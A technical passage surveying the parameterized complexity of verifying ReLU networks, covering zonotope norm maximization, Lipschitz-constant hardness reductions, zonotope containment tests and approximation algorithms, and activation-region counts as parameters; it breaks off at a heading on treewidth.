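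A norm is easy to maximize if its unit ball has few facets. The L∞ ball has 2d facets and the L₁ ball has 2^d, one for each vertex of the dual ball. Other balls can have many more. Kulmburg and Althoff, in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem*, introduce a zonotope norm to study containment. When the outer zonotope is centered at the origin and serves as the unit ball, it contains another zonotope exactly when all points of that other zonotope have norm at most 1. Since non-containment is W[1]-hard with respect to d, maximizing such a norm over a zonotope is too.

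For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the unit ball has no flat sides, so no finite list of directions is enough for every network. This doesn't prove that the problem is hard, and the 2025 open-problem note includes the question of whether it is FPT. Knauer, König and Werner (2013) had already proved, in *Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization*, that maximizing the Lₚ norm over polytopes given by inequalities is FPT with respect to d for p = 1 and W[1]-hard for every integer p ≥ 2. But their result doesn't extend to zonotopes given by generators, because a zonotope's list of inequalities can be exponentially long.

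### Choosing vertices on a circle

Three papers from August 2026 show that the problem is hard for the round norms. *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* reduces from Multicolored Clique, starting with the Euclidean norm. Its main idea is to use the roundness of the ball instead of spikes, because a convex function can't have an isolated peak in flat space but can have many separate peaks on a sphere.

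The construction uses two inputs per color instead of one. Each vertex of the color corresponds to a point on the unit circle with rational coordinates,

u_a = (1 − a², 2a)/(1 + a²) for a = 1, 2, 3, …

The first two points are (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Together with their opposites, they form the corners of a parallelogram. In the plane, every polygon that is symmetric about the origin is a zonotope, and half of its edges, suitably scaled, serve as generators. For this parallelogram, the support function is

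|0.3y₁ + 0.1y₂| + |0.3y₁ − 0.9y₂|.

Each absolute value takes two neurons with positive output weights. On the unit circle, the function is 1 at the four corners and smaller everywhere else. Halfway between (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), for example, it is about 0.95.

For k colors, the construction adds up k such functions, each multiplied by a positive rational weight ωᵢ, and chooses the weights so that their squares add up to 1. With three colors, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 would work. On the unit sphere in 2k dimensions, the sum equals

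1 − D²/2,

where D is the distance to the nearest point that selects one vertex of each color. At such a point, the pair of inputs for color i is ωᵢ times one of that color's points on the circle, or the opposite of this vector.

### Rewarding edges without negative weights

The network's output must also be larger for selections whose vertices are joined by edges. For each pair of colors, the proof constructs a function of the four inputs involved. Its value is 1 + δ if the two selected vertices are adjacent and 1 otherwise, for some small δ > 0. The function has to be a sum of terms |g·y|, because all output weights must be positive.

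This is possible because the points that represent pairs of vertices all have the same length and no two are parallel. By rotational symmetry, the average of |g·y| over all directions g is the same at every such point y. Slightly changing the weights on the directions can then raise this average at any chosen points and leave it unchanged at the others.

To prove that every pattern of small changes is possible, suppose that some pattern were not. Linear programming duality would then give coefficients αₘ, not all zero, for the points sₘ such that

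F(g) = α₁|g·s₁| + α₂|g·s₂| + …

is never negative, although the coefficients add up to at most 0. The average of F over all directions is a positive multiple of the sum of the coefficients, so it is at most 0. Since F is continuous and never negative, it must be 0 everywhere. But F bends along the hyperplane g·sₘ = 0 for every nonzero αₘ, and no other term bends there, so F can't be 0 everywhere.

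A linear program finds suitable directions in polynomial time. It only has to consider directions perpendicular to as many of the points as possible, and there are polynomially many of these in four dimensions.

The last step multiplies the edge functions by a small number η and adds them to the selection function. Moving an input a distance D away from a proper selection lowers the selection function by D²/2 and raises the scaled edge functions by at most ηΛD, where Λ bounds how fast the edge functions change before scaling. The net gain is therefore at most η²Λ²/2. Let δ be the smallest reward for any pair of colors. If η is at most δ/Λ², the net gain is at most half of the reward ηδ for a single edge, so moving away from a proper selection can't replace the reward lost from a missing edge.

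The maximum over the unit sphere is therefore larger by at least ηδ/2 when the graph has a multicolored clique. Because d = 2k, computing the L₂-Lipschitz constant of a convex network is W[1]-hard with respect to d, and no algorithm can do it in N^o(d) time under the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

### From the Euclidean norm to other exponents

A short calculation transfers the result from p = 2 to every other fixed rational p between 1 and ∞. It replaces each coordinate t of a point in the zonotope by the two coordinates 1 + εt and 1 − εt, for a very small ε. The new points belong to a zonotope with twice as many dimensions and one extra generator, (1, …, 1). For small ε,

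(1 + εt)^p + (1 − εt)^p ≈ 2 + p(p − 1)ε²t².

For p = 3, this is exact, and both sides equal 2 + 6ε²t². Summing over the coordinates shows that the p-th power of the Lₚ norm is approximately a constant plus p(p − 1)ε² times the squared Euclidean length. The zonotope also contains points that don't use the full extra generator, but the norm is never largest at those points. Maximizing the Lₚ norm in 4k dimensions therefore answers the question about the Euclidean norm in 2k dimensions.

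For p = 1, the factor p(p − 1) is 0, so the transfer fails. This is expected if FPT ≠ W[1], because the L₁ norm is tractable. The proof requires p to be rational to compute a suitable threshold for the norm itself.

If p is rational, so is the exponent q of the dual norm. The hardness result for norm maximization therefore implies that computing the Lₚ-Lipschitz constant of convex networks is W[1]-hard for every rational p between 1 and ∞, and this extends to deeper convex networks. The exponent in the lower bound matches that of the n^(d−1) algorithm up to a constant factor.

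### Two other proofs

Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove hardness only for p = 2, by a reduction from Partitioned Subgraph Isomorphism. This problem generalizes Multicolored Clique because the selected vertices only have to be adjacent where a given pattern graph has an edge. In their version, every pattern vertex has exactly three neighbors.

The zonotope makes a separate choice for each of the k pattern vertices and each of the 3k/2 pattern edges. Each choice corresponds to a corner of a polygon inscribed in a circle, and the generators also carry labels in further coordinates. When a chosen edge has a chosen vertex as its endpoint, both choices contribute the same label to a shared pair of coordinates. The labels are points on the unit circle, so the squared length of their sum is 4 if they agree and less if they don't. For example, it is 3.6 for the labels (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The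 total length therefore reaches its maximum possible value exactly when the chosen vertices are the endpoints of the chosen edges.

The 5k/2 choices and the 3k combinations of a pattern edge with one of its endpoints take two coordinates each. One further coordinate ensures that all choices are made properly, for a total of 11k + 1 dimensions. The hard networks have integer weights and output weights of 1, and each hidden neuron depends on at most nine inputs. The reduction also limits how quickly an algorithm can approximate the constant to high accuracy.

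The third proof is by Yang Cao, Haoran Qi and Hanzhi Wang. According to Das and colleagues, it is a reduction from binary constraint satisfaction, the problem of assigning values to variables so that given pairs of variables have compatible values. A special case of the reduction starts from Multicolored Clique. The result concerns the p-th power of the Lₚ norm.

| Proof | Exponents p | Source problem | Dimension | Excluded under ETH |
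|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao, Qi and Wang | every fixed rational p in (1, ∞) | binary constraint satisfaction, Multicolored Clique | 2k + 1 | N^o(d) |
| Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana | 2 | Partitioned Subgraph Isomorphism | 11k + 1 | N^o(d/log d) |
| Das and colleagues | every fixed rational p in (1, ∞) | Multicolored Clique | 2k for p = 2, otherwise 4k | N^o(d) |

Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana's time bound is slightly weaker because the known lower bound for their source problem also has a logarithm in the exponent.

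Das and colleagues report that language models found the first versions of their reductions in May 2026. The researchers corrected gaps and errors in these versions, then rewrote the proofs. They also cite an independent proof for p = 2 from July 2026. An automated AI pipeline produced it, using a reduction from Multicolored Clique in 2k + 1 dimensions.

As with positivity, the exact level of difficulty is still unknown. Maximizing an Lₚ norm over a zonotope is in W[P] with respect to d, but nobody has shown that it is in W[1] for p between 1 and ∞.

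## What can be approximated and what cannot

Some problems that are W[1]-hard with respect to d become fixed-parameter tractable if an answer within, say, 10% of the true value is enough. Examples are maximizing a norm over a zonotope and finding the factor by which one zonotope has to grow to contain another. But approximating the largest output of a network, even within a factor of a million, is probably not fixed-parameter tractable with respect to d.

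### The largest output of a network

Let M be the largest output of a network with one hidden layer on a box of inputs. Suppose an algorithm, given the network and the box, returns a number between M/c and M whenever M ≥ 0, for some fixed factor c. We run it on the bias-free clique network with a box around the origin.

For this network, M is positive if the graph has a multicolored clique and 0 otherwise. A number between M/c and M is positive exactly when M is, so the algorithm's answer shows whether the graph has a multicolored clique, no matter how large c is.

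Froese and colleagues state that, for any depth ℓ, approximating the maximum of an ℓ-layer network within any multiplicative factor is W[ℓ − 1]-hard with respect to d. Unless FPT = W[1], no algorithm that is FPT in d can guarantee such an approximation, even for one hidden layer.

The argument depends on measuring the error relative to M, which can be 0. It doesn't rule out an additive error that is small compared with how much the output could vary over the box. A grid search achieves this. Let s be the side length of the box and L the network's L∞-Lipschitz constant. We divide each side into t equal parts and evaluate the network at the centers of the t^d small boxes. Every input is within s/(2t) of a center, so the largest value we find is at most Ls/(2t) below M. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1% of Ls this way takes 50^d evaluations, regardless of the number of neurons.

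This guarantee is weak for the six-vertex clique network. Its L∞-Lipschitz constant is 48, and the labels run from 1 to 21, so Ls is 960. The error must be below 1 to distinguish a maximum of 6 from a maximum of 5, which requires dividing each side into 481 parts and performing about 111 million evaluations. Larger graphs have larger labels, so t must grow with the graph, and the number of evaluations grows like a power of |V| whose exponent is proportional to d. An algorithm with an absolute error below 1/2 for every network, regardless of its weights, would also solve the clique problem.

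### Norms over a zonotope

For the rest of this section, zonotopes are centered at the origin, with generator factors between −1 and 1. The support function at x is then the sum of |g·x| over all generators g.

Finding the longest vector in a zonotope exactly is W[1]-hard in d for the Euclidean norm. Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* that Vladimir Shenmaier gave an approximation algorithm that works for every norm. It finds a vector whose norm is at least 1 − ε times the maximum in time (1 + 2/ε)^d · n, up to a factor polynomial in d.

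We can obtain such a bound by searching a fixed set of directions. For the Euclidean norm, we choose vectors in the unit ball so that every point of the ball is within ε of one of them. We find them by adding points that are more than ε away from all earlier ones until no more fit. The balls of radius ε/2 around the chosen points don't overlap, and they all lie in a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most (1 + 2/ε)^d chosen points.

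For each chosen vector v, we compute the point of the zonotope that extends farthest in the direction v.

To see that one of these points is long enough, let z be the longest vector in the zonotope, M its length, and u = z/M. Some chosen v is within ε of u, so v·z is at least u·z − εM = (1 − ε)M. The point we computed for v has at least this inner product with v, and v has length at most 1, so the point has length at least (1 − ε)M. The same argument works for other norms if we take the vectors v from the unit ball of the dual norm.

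For ε = 0.1 and d = 5, there are at most 21^5 directions, or about 4 million. A zonotope with 1000 generators in five dimensions can have about 83 billion corners, which an exact search would have to list.

The search therefore also approximates Lipschitz constants of convex networks with one hidden layer, but not the maximum of a general network, which involves the difference of two support functions.

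### Replacing many generators by few

Another approach is to approximate the zonotope with one that has far fewer generators. Michel Talagrand showed that on the order of d log d generators are enough to approximate any zonotope in d dimensions up to a constant factor, and Cohen and Peng later gave an efficient construction, as Eisenbrand and colleagues recount. This number doesn't depend on how many generators the original has.

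The construction samples generators at random and lengthens the selected ones to make up for those left out. If it selects a generator with probability 1/10, for example, it multiplies that generator by 10, so the expected value of the support function stays the same in every direction.

Sampling generators with equal probability can give a very poor approximation. For example, 999 copies of the vector (1/999, 0) and one copy of (0, 1) generate a square, but a sample of 20 of these vectors would probably miss (0, 1) and generate only a line segment.

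Cohen and Peng therefore use Lewis weights, which measure how much each generator matters. To define them, we change coordinates so that the sum of vvᵀ/‖v‖ over all generators v is the identity matrix. This is called Lewis position, and a generator's weight is its length in these coordinates. The weights add up to d. The square is already in Lewis position, so (0, 1) has weight 1 and the 999 copies share the other unit. Sampling in proportion to the weights picks (0, 1) about half the time.

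Sampling error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so a relative error of ε requires a further factor of about 1/ε² in the number of generators. The number of corners of the reduced zonotope then depends only on d and ε, and we can list them all to find the largest norm. The original generators affect only the running time of the reduction, which is polynomial.

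This reduction is also called a subspace embedding. The vectors (g₁·x, …, gₙ·x) form a d-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space, and the reduction maps it into a space with fewer coordinates while nearly preserving the L₁ norm. Froese and colleagues use results on subspace embeddings to get a randomized FPT approximation algorithm for norm maximization. They note that Cao, Qi and Wang also have a deterministic algorithm.

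In June 2026, Reis and Rothvoss proved that a number of generators proportional to d is enough for any constant error, but their construction doesn't run in polynomial time.

### A linear program that tests containment

Control engineers often check zonotope containment with a test that Sadraddini and Tedrake introduced. The test solves a single linear program and either proves containment or gives no answer.

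Let g₁, …, g_p be the generators of the inner zonotope and h₁, …, h_q those of the outer one. The test tries to write every inner generator as a combination of outer generators,

gᵢ = γ₁ᵢh₁ + … + γ_qᵢh_q.

It also requires |γⱼ₁| + … + |γⱼ_p| ≤ 1 for each outer generator hⱼ, so all the inner generators share this limit.

If such coefficients exist, the inner zonotope lies inside the outer one. Every point of the inner zonotope has the form α₁g₁ + … + α_pg_p with each αᵢ between −1 and 1. If we substitute the combinations for the gᵢ, hⱼ gets the factor α₁γⱼ₁ + … + α_pγⱼ_p, whose absolute value is at most 1 because of the budget.

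The converse is false, and a cube gives a small counterexample. Let the inner zonotope be the cube with generators e₁ = (1, 0, 0), e₂ = (0, 1, 0) and e₃ = (0, 0, 1), and let the outer one have the generators

a = (½, ½, ½), b = (½, ½, −½), c = (½, −½, ½), d = (−½, ½, ½).

The outer zonotope contains all eight corners of the cube:

| Corner | Combination of outer generators |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | a + b + c + d |
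| (1, 1, −1) | a + b − c − d |
| (1, −1, 1) | a − b + c − d |
| (−1, 1, 1) | a − b − c + d |

The other four corners are the negatives of these, so the cube lies inside, but the test still fails. We can write e₁ as ½a + ½b + ½c − ½d, which uses 2 units of the budget. Since a = b + c + d, we can also change the coefficients to ½ + s, ½ − s, ½ − s and −½ − s for any number s, but their absolute values always add up to at least 2. The same is true of e₂ and e₃, so the three inner generators need at least 6 units, but the four outer generators provide only 4. The test succeeds only after we shrink the cube to 2/3 of its size.

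The test fails because it uses the same combination for each inner generator at every corner, while the table shows that different corners need different combinations. At (1, 1, 1), adding the standard combinations for e₁, e₂ and e₃ gives 3/2 · a + ½b + ½c + ½d, where the coefficient of a exceeds its limit.

The test is exact when there are only two inner generators. The inner zonotope is then a parallelogram with corners g₁ + g₂, g₁ − g₂ and their opposites. If β and β′ are the factors of hⱼ at the first two corners, we use (β + β′)/2 for g₁ and (β − β′)/2 for g₂. The absolute values of these two factors add up to the larger of |β| and |β′|, which is at most 1. The test is also exact if the outer generators are linearly independent, because each point can then be written as a combination of them in only one way.

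### How far off the test can be

Sadraddini and Tedrake ran the test on more than 10,000 random zonotopes in 3 to 10 dimensions with at most 12 generators. For each pair, they compared the largest inner zonotope that the test accepted with the largest one that actually fits. The accepted zonotope was less than 1% too small in nearly 98% of cases and never more than 10% too small. They needed a randomized search to find a pair for which containment holds but the test fails, and scaling the inner zonotope by 0.9915 was enough to make that pair pass. Random examples can be much easier than specially chosen ones such as the cube, where the loss is one third. The experiment couldn't cover high dimensions because the exact comparison requires listing corners.

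Kulmburg and colleagues proved a guarantee that covers every case. Let r again be the scaling factor that the outer zonotope needs to contain the inner one, and let R be the smallest factor for which the test succeeds. Then

r ≤ R ≤ √p · r,

where p is the number of inner generators. If R is at most 1, the inner zonotope is contained, and if R exceeds √p, it isn't. For values in between, the test alone doesn't settle the question. For the cube, r is 1, R is 1.5 and √3 is about 1.73. Computing R takes on the order of (pq)^3.5 operations for a fixed numerical accuracy.

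Sometimes the linear program's solution shows that R equals r. The program's dual has one vector for each inner generator. Kulmburg and colleagues proved that the test is exact for this pair of zonotopes if all these vectors are equal up to sign. If R is also greater than 1, the inner zonotope extends beyond the outer one in the direction of the common vector, so the corresponding network is positive at that vector.

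They also showed that when d is unrestricted, no algorithm can approximate r within a factor of 1 + ε in time polynomial in both N and 1/ε, unless P = NP. This remains true when the outer zonotope has fewer than twice as many generators as dimensions.

Under the stronger assumption that NP differs from RP, not even a constant-factor approximation is possible. RP is the class of problems with a polynomial-time randomized algorithm that never wrongly answers "yes" and answers "yes" at least half the time when that is correct. If some problems in NP have no such algorithm even in quasi-polynomial time, Kulmburg and colleagues can also rule out factors that grow faster than any power of log d but more slowly than any power of d.

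### Random sampling in high dimensions

The bound √p is weak for zonotopes with many generators. Reducing the inner zonotope to about d log d generators beforehand improves the factor to order √(d log d). Eisenbrand and colleagues achieve a factor of √(d/log d), up to a constant, with a randomized polynomial-time algorithm. To their knowledge, no polynomial-time method achieves a better factor, even when both zonotopes are given by their generators.

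The algorithm searches the inner zonotope Z for a point outside the outer set Q. It needs only a way to check whether a given point lies in Q, which can be done by linear programming when Q is a zonotope.

A simple version would test random corners of Z. For the cube [−1, 1]^100, the largest coordinate sum is 100, at the corner (1, …, 1). The sum at a random corner is typically about 10 in absolute value, and the largest sum among a million random corners is a little under 50. If Q only excludes points whose coordinates add up to more than 60, testing a million random corners would almost certainly miss the violation. In general, the largest coordinate sum among polynomially many random corners of a d-dimensional cube is about √(log d/d) of the maximum.

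For other zonotopes, a few long generators can dominate a random choice, so Eisenbrand and colleagues adjust the generators as they go. A single run has these steps:

1. Put the generators approximately into Lewis position, and set a scale λ to log d.
2. Draw a random Gaussian vector z. For each generator v, compute t = z·v/(Cλ‖v‖), where C is a constant.
3. Limit each t to the range from −1 to 1, multiply it by its generator, and record the sum as a point of Z.
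4. Divide every generator with |t| > 1 by |t|, change coordinates to match the shortened generators, and halve λ. Stop if λ is at most 1, and otherwise return to step 2.

This takes about log log d rounds. For any fixed direction, a run reaches √(log d/d) of Z's extent, up to a constant, with probability at least on the order of 1/(d log⁴ d). The proof is by contradiction. If good points were unlikely in every round, the shortening would preserve most of Z's extent in the given direction, while the changes of coordinates would make the vector for that direction much shorter. After enough rounds, the zonotope would have to reach outside a ball of radius √d that always contains it.

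The algorithm takes on the order of d log⁴ d runs to either find a point of Z outside Q or report that Q contains Z after scaling by the guaranteed factor. The report can be wrong, but more runs can make the probability of an error as small as we like. Eisenbrand and colleagues say that ChatGPT helped them develop the rescaling steps, which improved their earlier factor of √d/(log d)^(1/4).

An algorithm that can only query whether points lie in Q cannot achieve a better factor. Khot and Naor proved this when the inner set is a cube, and Eisenbrand and colleagues extended the result to every full-dimensional zonotope. If all queried points of Z lie in Q, the algorithm cannot determine whether Q contains all of Z or is just the convex hull of those points. With polynomially many points, the hull has so little volume that it must be scaled up by a factor on the order of √(d/log d) before it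 can contain Z.

This lower bound doesn't apply when we know the outer zonotope's generators, since an algorithm could use them in other ways. For explicit pairs, a large gap remains between √(d/log d) and the factors that Kulmburg and colleagues rule out.

For small d, Shenmaier's algorithm gives a much better approximation. It also applies to containment because r is the largest norm of any point in the inner zonotope when the outer zonotope is taken as the unit ball.

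| Method | Largest error factor | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | √p | (pq)^3.5 operations |
| Linear program after generator reduction | order of √(d log d) | polynomial |
| Adaptive sampling | order of √(d/log d) | polynomial, randomized |
| Shenmaier's algorithm | 1/(1 − ε) | (1 + 2/ε)^d · poly(N) |

### When the zonotopes nearly touch

Shenmaier's algorithm can approximate r to within 1% in FPT time, but deciding whether r is at most 1 is W[1]-hard. The difficult cases are those where r is extremely close to 1.

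The zonotopes Z⁺ and Z⁻ of the six-vertex clique network are an example. They have the same center, because the generators of each spike and stripe cancel, so we can move both to the origin. In the direction (1, 4, 13, 1), which represents the triangle, the support function of Z⁺ is 130 and that of Z⁻ is 129. The difference of 1 is the network's output. No other direction has a larger ratio of these two values, so r = 130/129, or about 1.008. If we delete the edge between 1 and 13, both values are 129 and r is exactly 1.

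Distinguishing the two graphs requires ε below 1/130. At ε = 1/130 and d = 4, the bound (1 + 2/ε)^d is about 4.6 billion directions.

The accuracy needed to detect a clique increases with the size of the graph. The labels can be as large as |V|³, and the support function of Z⁻ at a clique is at most on the order of |V|⁵. If the graph has a clique, r can therefore be as small as about 1 + 1/|V|⁵. With ε this small, Shenmaier's algorithm takes roughly |V|^(5d) steps, so it doesn't contradict the hardness of exact containment.

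The same calculation shows that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent d in (1 + 2/ε)^d is optimal up to a constant factor. If an algorithm could approximate r in ρ(d) · (1/ε)^o(d) · poly(N) time, then running it with ε on the order of 1/|V|⁵ would find a multicolored clique in ρ(k + 1) · |V|^o(k) time, which the hypothesis rules out.

For the same reason, a verifier can't simply replace both zonotopes by approximations with fewer generators. If each support function can be off by 1%, the difference between 130 and 129 can be off by about 2.6. The network's output at this point, which is really 1, could then appear to be anywhere from about −1.6 to 3.6, so even its sign is uncertain.

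The approximation is still useful when r is not too close to 1. Shenmaier's algorithm returns a value between (1 − ε)r and r, and a point of the inner zonotope with that norm. If the value is above 1, the point lies outside the outer zonotope, and a hyperplane separating the point from the outer zonotope gives an input where the network is positive. If the value is at most 1 − ε, then r is at most 1, so the network is never positive. Only values between 1 − ε and 1 leave the sign undecided. Halving ε roughly halves this interval but multiplies the running time by up to 2^d.

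## Neuron count, region count, sparsity and precision as parameters

Exact verification is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of hidden neurons, at any depth and with any number of inputs. It is also tractable in the number of activation regions that occur, and in the input dimension combined with the number of bits per input. None of sparse connections, small weights or a tree-like network graph is enough to make it tractable.

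### Trying every activation pattern

Let s be the total number of hidden neurons. A verifier can go through all 2^s activation patterns and solve a linear program for each. The program maximizes the output over the points of the input region where the neurons active in the pattern have preactivation at least 0 and the others have preactivation at most 0. If no such point exists, the pattern never occurs and the verifier skips it. The output is positive somewhere exactly when one of the maxima is positive. Each linear program takes polynomial time, so the total running time is 2^s · poly(N).

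The three-neuron network with five regions has eight patterns. Three of the eight linear programs have no solution. For example, a and b can't both be off, because that would require x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1.

At a thousand linear programs per second, this method takes about 17 minutes for 20 neurons, 12 days for 30 and 35 years for 40.

A network with few neurons also has few effective inputs. If the first hidden layer has 20 neurons, the output depends only on 20 weighted sums of the inputs, even if the input is an image with 784 pixels. But a network with three inputs can have thousands of neurons, so hardness in d doesn't carry over to s.

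Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm runs in 2^o(s) · poly(N) time, so trying all patterns is optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent. This follows from Sälzer and Lange's 3-SAT network, which has two neurons per variable and one per clause. A formula can have far more clauses than variables, but by the sparsification lemma of Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane, the hypothesis also rules out 3-SAT algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables plus clauses.

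Unlike verification, training can be hard even for very small networks. In *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, Froese and Hertrich proved that deciding whether four ReLU neurons in one hidden layer can fit a data set exactly is W[1]-hard with respect to the input dimension d. The best exact algorithm they cite takes about 2^k · D^(dk) steps for k neurons and D data points. A verifier knows the weights and only has to consider whether each neuron is on or off, while in training the weights are unknown and each neuron's hyperplane can divide the data points in roughly D^d ways.

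### Unstable neurons

On a limited input region, many neurons may never switch between on and off. Suppose that in the two-sensor example the first reading lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and the second between 0.3 and 0.45. Then x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.05 and 0.4, so one neuron is always on, the other is always off, and a single linear program is enough for exact verification.

A verifier generally starts by computing quick bounds on every preactivation. If the bounds leave u neurons unstable, meaning their preactivations could be positive or negative, it needs to solve only 2^u linear programs. For a network with 10,000 neurons, 20 of them unstable, that is about a million linear programs.

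The number u depends on the bounding method as well as on the network and the region. In the three-neuron network, let x range from 0.6 to 0.9. Both first-layer neurons are on, with h_a between 0.6 and 0.9 and h_b between 0.1 and 0.4. Interval arithmetic treats these ranges as independent and puts the preactivation 4h_a + 2h_b − 3 between −0.4 and 1.4, so c counts as unstable. But both values depend on x, with h_a = x and h_b = 1 − x, so the preactivation is 2x − 1. This is at least 0.2, so c is always on.

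Verification is FPT in u if the bounds can be computed in polynomial time. The lower bound for s also applies to u, because every neuron of the 3-SAT network switches within the unit cube.

### Regions that actually occur

Even 2^u can far exceed the number of regions. A network with one input and 100 neurons that switch at 100 different points has 100 unstable neurons on any interval containing those points, but only 101 regions.

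Let R be the number of full-dimensional activation regions inside the input region. A verifier can find these regions by adding neurons one at a time, layer by layer, just as it can add hyperplanes for a single layer. For each region on its current list, one linear program tests whether the new neuron splits it.

Adding neurons never reduces the number of regions, so the list never has more than R entries. The search takes at most about s · R linear programs, plus R more to maximize the output. The running time is polynomial in both R and N, which is a much stronger bound than FPT requires.

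*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) illustrates a network with two inputs, three neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second. The three first-layer lines, added one at a time, produce 2, 4 and then 7 regions. The fourth neuron's boundary is a closed ring of six line segments, each of which splits one region, bringing the count to 13. The search needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 = 14 tests, compared with the bound of 4 · 13 = 52.

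Testing one neuron at a time also avoids the cells outside the current region that ComputeRegions lists and then drops.

The inequalities that describe a region are also mostly redundant when there are many neurons. Gaines and Bi proved that, for almost all choices of weights, a region has on average at most 2d neighbors, regardless of width and depth. In a network with five inputs and 300 neurons, up to 300 inequalities describe each region, but on average at most ten form its sides. In their experiments on trained networks, the most common number of neighbors was just below 2d.

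The search takes time polynomial in the region count R, which is consistent with the hardness results for small d. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, R for the hard networks is a power whose exponent grows in proportion to d.

### Which regions to count

R counts activation regions, which depend on the network's neurons and not just on the function it computes. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of a linear region in the literature and showed that they can give different numbers. One of their examples is a network with six neurons that computes

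max(−x₂, min(0, −x₁)).

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| different affine functions | 3 |
| convex pieces | 4 |
| full-dimensional activation regions | 5 |
| all activation patterns that occur | 7 |

The output is −x₂ on an area that isn't convex, so covering it takes two convex pieces. Activation patterns divide the same area into three parts. The last two patterns occur only on the line x₂ = 0.

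For networks with two hidden layers, verification is not in XP with respect to the number of affine functions, unless P = NP. We can show this with a network that Stargalla and colleagues construct from a logical formula. The network outputs 0 everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable, and otherwise it is positive near every satisfying assignment. Suppose a verifier took polynomial time on every network that computes a single affine function. We could run it on this network for that many steps. If it finished, we would know from its answer whether the formula is satisfiable. If it didn't finish, the network would have more than one affine function, so the formula would be satisfiable. Either way, we would have solved an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

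This difficulty does not arise with one hidden layer. A verifier can use the sums from the convexity test to find the hyperplanes where all bends cancel, and remove them. Stargalla and colleagues show that the remaining cells are exactly the connected regions on which the function is affine.

### How many regions trained networks have

Trained networks seem to have far fewer regions than the worst-case bounds allow. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) trained networks of several shapes on images of handwritten digits and counted the activation regions in planes through the origin and two random training images. At the start of training, a plane contained about s²/2 regions, where s is the number of neurons. During training, the number fell slightly, then recovered, and never grew exponentially. For three hidden layers of 20 neurons,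 s²/2 is 1,800, while the worst-case bound for a plane is 211³, or about 9.4 million.

The networks behaved similarly when Hanin and Rolnick trained them to memorize random data, where more regions would have been useful. They argue that a deep network has many regions only if a typical neuron switches on and off repeatedly across the input space. That requires very large gradients or carefully coordinated weights, and gradient descent rarely produces either.

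They also proved an upper bound for random weights. In a large enough cube, the expected number of regions per unit of volume is at most (Ts)^d/d! when s is at least d, where T depends on the size of the gradients and the distribution of the biases. Heuristically, the whole input space should have about s^d/d! regions, the same as for a single hidden layer with s neurons. For five inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons, this is about 2 × 10^10, compared with a worst-case bound of about 5 × 10^23.

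For typical networks, the exponent therefore seems to lack the factor ℓ − 1 but still contain d. The measurements in planes can't show how the number of regions grows with d. For networks with fewer neurons than inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's bound is just 2^s.

### Counting regions is hard too

Knowing R in advance would help a verifier choose a method, but computing it is probably infeasible in general. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting regions is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula.

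Their proof uses a result of Nathan Linial on hyperplane arrangements. For each edge of a graph, the network has a neuron max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ), which switches where xᵢ = xⱼ. A triangle gives three planes, which divide the space into six regions, one for each order of the three values. These correspond to the six ways of directing the triangle's edges without creating a cycle. The other two ways create a cycle, which would require a value to be larger than itself. Counting such acyclic orientations is #P-complete for general graphs.

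It is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number of regions of a network with one hidden layer to within a polynomial factor. For three or more hidden layers and the four definitions of a region that depend only on the function, Stargalla and colleagues proved that achieving any approximation ratio better than 1/(2^d + 1) is NP-hard. They modify the formula network so that 2^d regions with nonzero output surround each satisfying assignment. An unsatisfiable formula then gives one region, and a satisfiable one gives at least 2^d + 1, which is 1,025 for ten variables.

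For two hidden layers, the construction adds up k copies of the original network, each with its own inputs. If the formula is satisfiable, each copy can be zero or nonzero independently of the others, which gives at least 2^k regions. If it is unsatisfiable, the sum is still zero everywhere.

R is still a reasonable parameter, because a verifier can search for regions without knowing R in advance. It can set a limit of, say, a million regions and start splitting. It either finishes with an exact answer or stops when it exceeds the limit, in which case it has an answer only if it has already found a counterexample.

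### Sparse connections and small weights

Positivity is W[1]-hard with respect to d even for sparse networks with small weights. In the clique network of Froese and colleagues, each hidden neuron has at most two inputs, with weights of 4, 8 or 16, and all output weights are 1 or −1. Removing connections or restricting weights to a few values, as engineers often do to save memory, therefore does not by itself remove this hardness.

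Limiting the connections in both directions doesn't help without a limit on d, because 3-SAT is NP-hard even when every variable appears in at most four clauses. In the corresponding network, each hidden neuron has at most three inputs and each input feeds at most six neurons. If d is also small, the problem becomes easy. When each input feeds at most Δ neurons, at most dΔ neurons in the first hidden layer depend on the input, so a network with one hidden layer has at most 2^(dΔ) activation patterns to try.

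The only large numbers in the clique network are the biases, which can reach about 16|V|³ because they contain the vertex labels. They take on the order of log |V| bits, or at most 34 bits for 1000 vertices. For networks with one hidden layer, hardness in d requires biases that grow. If all hidden weights and biases are integers from −B to B, there are only (2B + 1)^(d+1) possible neurons, and a verifier can merge identical neurons by adding their output weights. The number of cells is then bounded by a function of d and B, so the problem is FPT in d and B together.

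This advantage disappears with a second hidden layer. The first layer can pass on the positive inputs and produce many copies of a neuron that always outputs 1. A second-layer neuron can then simulate a bias of −1000 by taking 1000 of these copies as inputs, each with weight −1. We can therefore use polynomially many copies to rebuild the clique network with weights and biases of constant size. The rebuilt network is no longer sparse, because its second-layer neurons take many copies as inputs.

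### Treewidth of the network graph

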